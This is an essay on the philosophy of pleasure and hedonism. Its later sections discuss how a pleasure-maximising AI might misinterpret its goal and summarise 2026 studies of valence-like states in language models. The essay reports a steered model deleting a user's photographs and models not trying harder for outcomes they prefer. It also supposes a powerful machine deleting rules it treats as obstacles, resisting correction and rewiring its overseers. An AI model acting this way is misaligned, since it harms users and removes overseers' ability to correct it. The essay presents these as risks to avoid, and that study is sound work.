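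An error theory about pain would also be hard to apply to an episode that Dennett describes. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles, for a general anaesthetic. They operated on patients who were fully conscious but couldn't move or cry out. Afterwards the patients complained of excruciating pain, but the doctors didn't believe them, perhaps partly because many were small children. Eventually a doctor took curare himself in a careful test and confirmed what the patients had said.

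If nothing is ever pain, the patients' complaints were false and the doctors were right to reject them. An error theorist could say that something terrible did happen to the patients, but that "pain" is the wrong word for it. She would then need another word for it, and a hedonist could use that word instead.

The philosopher Jennifer Corns wants scientists to give up the category of pain, a position called scientific eliminativism. SelfAwarePatterns' *The complex composition of pain* (2020), a blog post about her work, explains that she rejects the stronger eliminativism the post attributes to Dennett. One of her reasons for giving up the category is that some people insist they are in pain but aren't bothered by it, which she takes to count against defining pain as a negative feeling about a bodily sensation.

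A proposal about scientific terms doesn't require any change in everyday speech. Patients can still tell their doctors they are in pain, and the doctors should still believe them. But a scientist testing a new drug might report its effects on the pain's intensity and unpleasantness separately, because a drug that acted like morphine would otherwise seem both to work and to fail.

### When to replace a word

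Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, defend selective eliminativism, the view that people should drop a fragmented term in some discussions and keep it in others. Their first rule of thumb is that the case for dropping a term is stronger the more theoretical roles it has, because it probably means something slightly different in each. Their second is that the case is stronger the more an argument depends on the term, because a small difference in meaning can then change the conclusion.

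Their example of "hard" shows why context matters. In materials science, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, dent, break or machine. A scientist who cares about these differences should say which property she means, but someone complaining about a hard mattress has no reason to choose another word.

Taylor and Vickers argue that keeping a word and defining it, instead of replacing it, often fails, and they give an example from the philosophy of physics. Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics is inconsistent, and he stated what he meant by a "theory". Other philosophers said he was wrong, although at least one of them agreed with him almost completely about what the theory contained. Readers tend to have firm ideas about what a familiar word means and don't always give them up when an author defines it differently. A new term is less likely to cause this problem.

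"Pleasure" has several roles in arguments about hedonism. Pleasure is supposed to be something people know by introspection, seek for its own sake and feel in different amounts, and that scientists can measure in the brain. It is also supposed to be the only thing that is good in itself. The whole doctrine depends on what the word refers to, because replacing felt pleasantness with liking changes what hedonists should promote. Both of Taylor and Vickers's rules therefore imply that hedonists should use more exact terms.

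A hedonist might argue that introspection shows pleasure to be good, that a new drug increases pleasure in rats, and that the drug therefore does the rats some good. If the evidence about the drug is that the rats stick out their tongues more often when they taste sugar, "pleasure" means a feeling in the first premise and a liking reaction in the second. Once she replaces "pleasure" with "feeling" in one and "liking reaction" in the other, she can see that she needs another premise, that the rats' liking reactions are felt.

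Taylor and Vickers think you can stop using a word for something without first settling whether it is a natural kind. This helps because nobody has settled whether pleasure is one. If it turns out to be a single property, hedonists who used more exact terms will only have been overcautious. The new terms might also need to be split, as "felt pleasantness" would if there were several hedonic tones. But a term can be useful without being exact in every respect. "Felt pleasantness" already separates feelings from unfelt reactions, which is enough for the argument about the rats.

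Dropping a word can also hinder research. Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, argue that a fragmented concept is worth keeping if it helps people investigate something they don't yet understand. The philosopher Fiona Cowie thinks that conflicts among the several meanings of "gene" led to discoveries that biologists might have missed if they had dropped any of those meanings too soon. "Pleasure" may be useful in the same way. It connects research on taste, addiction and mood, and someone who studied only liking might never ask how liking becomes a feeling.

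This is a good reason for psychologists to keep the word as a name for what they study, but a weaker reason for hedonists to keep it in their doctrine. A biologist can look for genes without knowing exactly what they are, but a hedonist who says that only pleasure is good has already made a claim about value, and other people need to know what that claim is.

### What the hedonist can still say

A hedonist can avoid the word "pleasure" and say that only felt pleasantness is good in itself and only felt unpleasantness is bad in itself. The difference between liking and feeling makes "only pleasure is good" neither true nor false, but this claim doesn't have that problem. It implies that the operations under curare were terrible for the patients, that an intense pain isn't bad in itself if morphine has made it completely inoffensive, and that neither a joyless craving nor an unfelt liking reaction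 is good in itself.

She can no longer ask whether an unfelt liking reaction is really pleasure, but she loses little, because she can still ask whether such reactions occur and whether they are good. She may also find that she disagrees with other hedonists. Two people can both accept that only pleasure is good, while one values liking whether or not anyone feels it and the other values only feelings. Because they state their view in the same words, they may not notice that they disagree about whether a night of unfelt liking would be worth anything.

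Hedonism may also seem less attractive when it is stated more exactly, as a claim about felt pleasantness. In most of the examples that come to mind, people want their pleasures, enjoy them and think well of them. It's easier to believe that this combination is good than that the feeling alone is good. Suppose someone secretly drugs a widower at his wife's funeral, so that he feels wonderful for an hour when he wants to grieve. A hedonist who talks about "pleasure" can say that an hour he didn't want was no real pleasure to him. If she talks about felt pleasantness, she has to say that the hour was good for him in itself, and that any objection to the drug must be about its other effects.

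## A machine told to maximise pleasure

Someone who drugs a widower at a funeral can see how he reacts and decide never to do it again, but a machine powerful enough to drug everyone might not give people a second chance. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, explore this danger with a story about a genie. The genie will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. It can achieve its goals by methods nobody expects, and it follows instructions literally, without common sense. They think a machine far more capable than humans could be like this, and they ask what it might do if its programmers told it to maximise pleasure.

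The machine's behaviour depends on how its programmers define "pleasure". Suppose they define it as the "gloss" that the brain's hedonic hotspots add to sensations. On this account, a taste becomes pleasant only when a hotspot adds further brain activity. The machine could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people sense. Or it could rebuild their brains so that they get the maximum gloss from one experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground.

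Suppose the programmers instead define pleasure as any reward signal, whether in the brain's dopamine system or in a computer program. The machine might then fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each raising its reward signal as high as it can. This definition gives the machine no reason to keep any humans.

The first definition refers to liking. The second includes dopamine signals, which have more to do with wanting, and reward signals in programs, which may have nothing to do with valence. A reward signal is a number that a learning algorithm uses to adjust a program's behaviour, and a program could raise that number without liking, craving or feeling anything. A machine told to maximise pleasure might therefore produce billions of blissful people if it used the first definition, but a universe in which nobody feels anything if it used the second.

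Defining suffering might matter less than defining pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm think a machine told to minimise human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly. It would do this whether "suffering" meant unpleasant feelings, minding them or trying to escape them, because death ends all three.

### Ideal preferences and the hedonist's reply

Muehlhauser and Helm expect readers to dislike the worlds that a pleasure-maximising machine would create, and they conclude that pleasure isn't the only thing people value. They don't think satisfying people's present desires would be a safe goal either. Those desires conflict, so it might be easier for the machine to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

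Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories, which say that what matters is what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she didn't. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a version for all of humanity called coherent extrapolated volition. One advantage is that people's values could keep improving after the machine is built. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody knows whose values to include, how to work out what those people would want, or how far they would agree.

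A hedonist can easily reject the world of tiny digital minds. If she thinks only felt pleasantness is good, she never wanted high numbers, and the definition is at fault. The world where people lie on the ground is harder for her to reject, because they might feel wonderful. She could say that it seems bad only because we imagine how it looks instead of how it feels. Carlsmith has defended such pleasure, sometimes called "hedonium", against people who dismiss it because it doesn't sound appealing, even though he rejects the hedonist's argument from introspection. But this reply doesn't answer Wendell's objection, because he thought it was wrong to put the physicist in a machine against her will and didn't underestimate how pleasant her illusions would be.

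The hedonist can also fairly point out that Muehlhauser and Helm are looking for a universe that people want, while hedonism is about what is good, and people can want things that aren't good for them. But this distinction would do little to reassure people whose brains the machine was about to rebuild.

The hedonist's best reply is that ideal preferences don't remove the need to say what pleasure is. If well-informed people would want more pleasure, the machine's instructions still have to specify whether to give them liking or felt pleasantness. "Want" is ambiguous too. Muehlhauser and Helm say that the dopamine system implements human desire, but what people would want on reflection is closer to considered desire than to incentive salience. Later in the chapter, they distinguish a brain system that repeats whatever worked before from one that represents outcomes and plans for them. They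 suggest that researchers might work out a person's values from the planning system, because it may be the one that person would endorse if they understood their own brain. The hedonist can choose felt pleasantness for a similar reason.

### When better science breaks up the goal

If a programmer tries to avoid this choice by giving the machine an ordinary concept of pleasure and letting it learn the details, the machine might discover that the concept covers several properties. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. An agent faces an ontological crisis if it adopts a better ontology, or model of what the world contains, and its goal no longer has a definite meaning. For example, a machine that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then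 adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its new ontology may not include them at all.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the machine's own inputs. A programmer could tell it to maximise the reading on a pleasure meter. That instruction would still apply however neuroscience changed, but the machine could follow it by taping the needle to the top of the scale. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people care about what a signal stands for, and the machine might manipulate the signal.

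He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let *U* be the value that the agent gives to each state in its old ontology, and let φ(*t* | *s*) be the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *t*. The value of *s* is then

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both until each ontology predicts as well as possible what the other predicts about the agent's movements and observations.

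De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model is then corrected to five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of his program. The last column is for a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

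| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal still applies because both corridors have a right-hand end that the agent can recognise. The other goal partly carries over to a cell that the old ontology didn't contain. De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, covers only a certain class of ontologies, and would take too much computation for large ones.

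Pleasure is more like the second cell than the end of the corridor. Ordinary enjoyment would match the old concept well, but craving without enjoyment and liking without feeling would match it only partly. This method would value these states by how well they fill the old concept's role in predictions, which is a poor guide to what is good. If the machine had used "pleasure" mainly to predict what animals pursue, wanting would be an excellent match, and after the translation the machine would count the rats at the electrified rod as enjoying themselves.

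### Chili peppers and fireplaces

Yudkowsky's answer, in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, begins from what people value rather than what they predict. He imagines that we value warmth for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. He recommends concluding that heat is real, that it consists of moving particles, and that a warm summer is still better than a cold winter, rather than despairing because there is "really" no heat. If something we value turns out to consist of something else, he thinks we should by default value that other thing as we valued the first.

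He then considers a harder case, in which we had counted both the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as valuable warmth. By default, both keep their value, and we conclude that there are two kinds of valuable warm things. But learning how different they are might change how we feel about them, and then it isn't obvious which we should go on valuing.

Pleasure might be like either example. If the brain builds a pleasant feeling from simpler ingredients, the feeling is like heat, and is no less valuable for having parts. But the parts may not be valuable on their own, just as loose threads don't warm feet the way a sock does. A machine that produced the ingredients of pleasure separately might therefore produce nothing of value.

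If people have used "pleasure" for both liking and wanting, the chili pepper is a better comparison. Yudkowsky's default would then give the same result as the disjunctive reading, and craving would keep its value. But this is a case for abandoning the default. A chili pepper does little for someone who values warmth because she hates being cold. Similarly, a hedonist who values pleasure for how it feels has no reason to value a craving that brings no enjoyment.

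Yudkowsky suggests how to revise a theory of value that rests on a factual mistake. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could go back to their original feelings about warmth and apply them to what they now knew, rather than look for the most similar fluid. A hedonist who believed that pleasure was a single quantity in the brain can likewise give up that belief and ask what she cared about before she adopted it.

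Consistency doesn't determine what an agent should value. An agent that values moving particles, or one that has lost all interest in warmth, has no wish to change. Yudkowsky appeals to people who haven't yet decided what to value, and says it wouldn't be especially sensible to end up valuing nothing. A machine that took "pleasure" to mean wanting could be equally consistent. However intelligent it was, it might never find a reason within its own goal to reconsider.

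### Spending a budget of 100

A simple example shows what the machine would do under each answer. Suppose it has 100 units of resources to use on one person. Producing a unit of liking takes 5, a unit of wanting takes 1 and a unit of evaluation takes 2. These numbers are invented, but wanting would plausibly take fewer resources than liking, since the hotspots for liking are small and seem to depend on each other.

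| What "pleasure" refers to | How the machine scores a plan | What it buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | Units of liking | 20 units of liking |
| Any component | The largest component | 100 units of wanting |
| A weighted combination | 0.6 × liking + 0.2 × wanting + 0.2 × evaluation | 100 units of wanting |
| All components together | The smallest component | 12.5 units of each |
| Nothing | The same score for every plan | Anything, or nothing at all |

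Under the disjunctive reading, any one component counts as pleasure, so the machine produces whichever one it can make most of with its budget. The person gets a hundred units of wanting and no liking. Under the error theory, this plan is no better or worse than one that produces twenty units of liking, or than leaving the budget unspent. Partial denotation gives little guidance either. If all three components are candidates, one plan is definitely more pleasant than another only if it produces more of each, so twenty units of liking can't be ranked against a hundred of wanting.

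A machine that counted only liking would do much better, but it might produce liking that nobody feels. Suppose that making a unit of liking conscious uses another 5 of the budget. The budget would then cover ten units of felt liking or twenty of unfelt liking, and a machine that counted both equally would choose the twenty. A person told to promote liking would probably produce felt pleasure anyway, because she would do something like cook someone a good meal. The machine could produce liking in other ways, so its goal would have to mention feeling explicitly.

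The weighted sum gives liking three times the weight of wanting, but the machine spends its whole budget on wanting because that adds the most to the score per unit spent. A unit of budget adds 0.2/1, or 0.20, if spent on wanting, 0.6/5, or 0.12, if spent on liking, and 0.2/2, or 0.10, if spent on evaluation. These returns stay the same however much of a component the person already has, so moving a unit from liking to wanting always raises the score by 0.08.

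With any linear sum and fixed prices, the machine spends its whole budget on the component with the highest ratio of weight to price, unless there is a tie. A small change in the weights can therefore move the whole budget to a different component. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the returns are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10, and the machine buys only liking. It would also switch to liking under the original weights if the price of liking fell below 3, even though a cheaper drug doesn't change what pleasure is or why it is good.

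This problem was less obvious when a hedonist used weights to compare a concert with a video game, because both already contained a mixture of the properties. A machine that can design its own options has no reason to keep that mixture.

Some other rules do keep it:

| Rule | Liking | Wanting | Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest component | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Product, with the weights as powers | 12 | 20 | 10 |
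| Weighted sum of square roots | 10.9 | 30.3 | 7.6 |
| Weighted sum, with at least 15 units of liking | 15 | 25 | 0 |

The first two rules give the contented person in the garden a score of zero, so a machine following either one would try to make her crave something.

Taking square roots makes each further unit of a component count for less. A hedonist then has to explain why the twentieth unit of liking is worth less than the first, if it feels just as good. If the machine can create new minds without using any of the budget, dividing the budget between four people instead of giving it all to one doubles the total score, because each person's first units count for the most. The machine would therefore prefer a great many minds with a tiny amount of pleasure each, which is rather like one of the worlds that Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to avoid.

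A minimum amount of liking is easier to understand, but someone has to justify the number. Once the machine has produced those fifteen units of liking, it uses the rest of its resources to produce wanting, as before.

Looking for a rule that preserves a mixture of pleasure's components may be a mistake. If only felt pleasantness is good, a hedonist should want the machine to devote all its resources to it, and a balanced plan would waste some of them on craving. Maximising one component is a fault only if other components also matter or if it is the wrong one. People who still find a life of pure felt pleasantness disturbing may be objecting to hedonism itself, in which case no formula for pleasure will satisfy them.

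### Pleasure-like and pain-like states in language models

Whether tiny digital minds could have pleasure depends partly on which component the word refers to. Researchers have begun to look for related states in language models, but they use the term "functional welfare" in two ways, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out. Some mean a model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals, which resembles the evaluative component. Others mean any behaviour that would be a sign of good or bad welfare in a being with moral status, which could involve several components.

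In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied models' choices. They recorded the internal activity of seven models while the models processed passages about states such as contentment and dread, and extracted a pattern that distinguished the positive passages from the negative ones. They could then steer a model by adding this pattern, or its opposite, to the model's activity. In their main test, a model wrote six passages about each of two imaginary zones with meaningless names, without steering. It then processed the same passages with steering applied only during those about one zone. The researchers then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

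The words were the same in every condition, but positive steering made models more likely to choose the zone and negative steering made them less likely. Five of the seven models clearly showed this effect. Berg and Kaiser also gave one of these models a tool that removed steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, about 7% under random patterns, and 4% to 5% under positive steering. It rarely used another tool to give itself positive steering.

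These tests measure motivation, so they are closest to the wanting component and its negative counterpart. They may also involve evaluation. Steering passages that described visits by someone called Maya affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, so the hidden pattern seems to mark a zone as good or bad regardless of who visited it. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the rats' facial expressions, so it doesn't measure liking separately. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether the models experience anything.

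Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found something like evaluation without wanting. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted further choices with about 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition. The researchers told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking.

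Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about chance. When the researchers urged a model to try harder, the judges preferred its work 76.8% of the time. So the models could do better work, but working for a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do it.

The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but in *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the study, the researchers reply that harmful outcomes in the same sort of prompt did make the work worse. A reader of the post mentioned a second paper. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' statements about their motivation match the tasks they choose. The researchers answer that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may be predicting how well it will do it. Their own result concerns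 only incentives attached to writing tasks, so it doesn't show that language models have no motivation of any kind. The models in Berg and Kaiser's study did act on negative steering.

A model's reports can also fail to match its behaviour. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pattern from 25 models that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear and other negative states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to three models and asked them whether anything had changed. One model didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials. But when it had to either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% with a similar pattern for sadness.

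Ferrara's questions measure the ability to report a state, which is how psychologists usually look for conscious feeling in people. The models' failure to report pain doesn't show whether they felt anything, and a correct report wouldn't have either. The word "pain" may also be misleading, because Tagliabue and colleagues think the pattern mainly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm rather than making them try to escape the state.

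Researchers have already tried maximising one of these measures on a small scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, also from 2026, describes "euphorics", which are text and images designed to be as attractive as possible to a model, as measured by its choices between pairs of options. One is a list of comforts such as warm sunlight, fresh bread and the laughter of children. The images look like noise to people. In contrived tests, models chose the text over saving a human life.

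These inputs also made the models describe themselves more positively, which the Center takes as evidence that its measures reflect a single property. That may be so, but the models could also have been responding to cheerful words. Their choices are of the kind that failed to motivate better work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. A machine that filled the universe with euphorics for language models might therefore maximise a ranking without producing any wanting, liking or feeling.

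### Leaving the target open to correction

If nobody knows which component matters, a machine should not commit to one too early. Suppose the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are its programmers' probabilities that each component is pleasure, rather than a theory of pleasure's ingredients. Suppose also, though this is doubtful, that a unit of pleasure is worth the same whichever component it turns out to be. If the machine has to act now, it still produces 100 units of wanting, with an expected value of 20.

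If the machine can learn the answer first, it has a 60% chance of producing 20 units of liking, a 20% chance of producing 100 of wanting and a 20% chance of producing 50 of evaluation, for an expected value of 42. Even if the research used up half the budget, the expected value would be 21, slightly more than it gets by acting immediately. A machine that treated the same weights as a definition of pleasure would gain nothing from waiting, because it would have nothing to learn about its goal.

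Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a powerful machine would treat a rule outside its goal as an obstacle. It could delete the rule or build another machine without it. This is a reason to build uncertainty about what "pleasure" refers to into the goal itself. A machine that is trying to find out what its goal refers to has some reason to let people correct it, as long as it expects them to know something it doesn't. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident. If it becomes confident too soon, it stops accepting correction while it is still mistaken.

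The form of the correction can also favour one component. If people correct the machine by choosing between outcomes, their choices may reflect wanting, and the machine could win their approval with something hard to resist, such as a slot machine. If people rate how they feel, their ratings come closer to felt pleasantness but leave out unfelt liking and animals that can't report. Asking people to explain their judgements won't always help. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

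People could also look at a predicted future and reject it if it horrified them. Arbital considers letting one person preview the results of different ways of working out what people would want, and then choose between them. One objection it gives is that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared little about dying gloriously in battle, though most of us think that future is better. A hedonist could say that someone horrified by people lying happily on the ground is making a similar mistake, while her critics could say the horror is justified because those lives lack something important.

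More neuroscience won't settle that disagreement, because it can't show whether felt pleasantness is good, or the only good. It might show when liking occurs without feeling, or whether pleasantness is one quality or several. Keeping the machine's target open gives people time to argue about the value of pleasantness, but somebody still has to decide whose arguments count and when the machine may act on them.

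In the meantime, the machine should avoid changes that people can't undo, especially changes to the people meant to correct it. If it rebuilt their brains so that they approved of everything, it could no longer use their approval to check for mistakes. It could still do a lot of good, such as treating a severe toothache. The toothache feels bad, the patient minds it and she tries to get rid of it, so treating it makes sense whichever of these properties makes it suffering. Giving a hungry person a good meal is equally safe.
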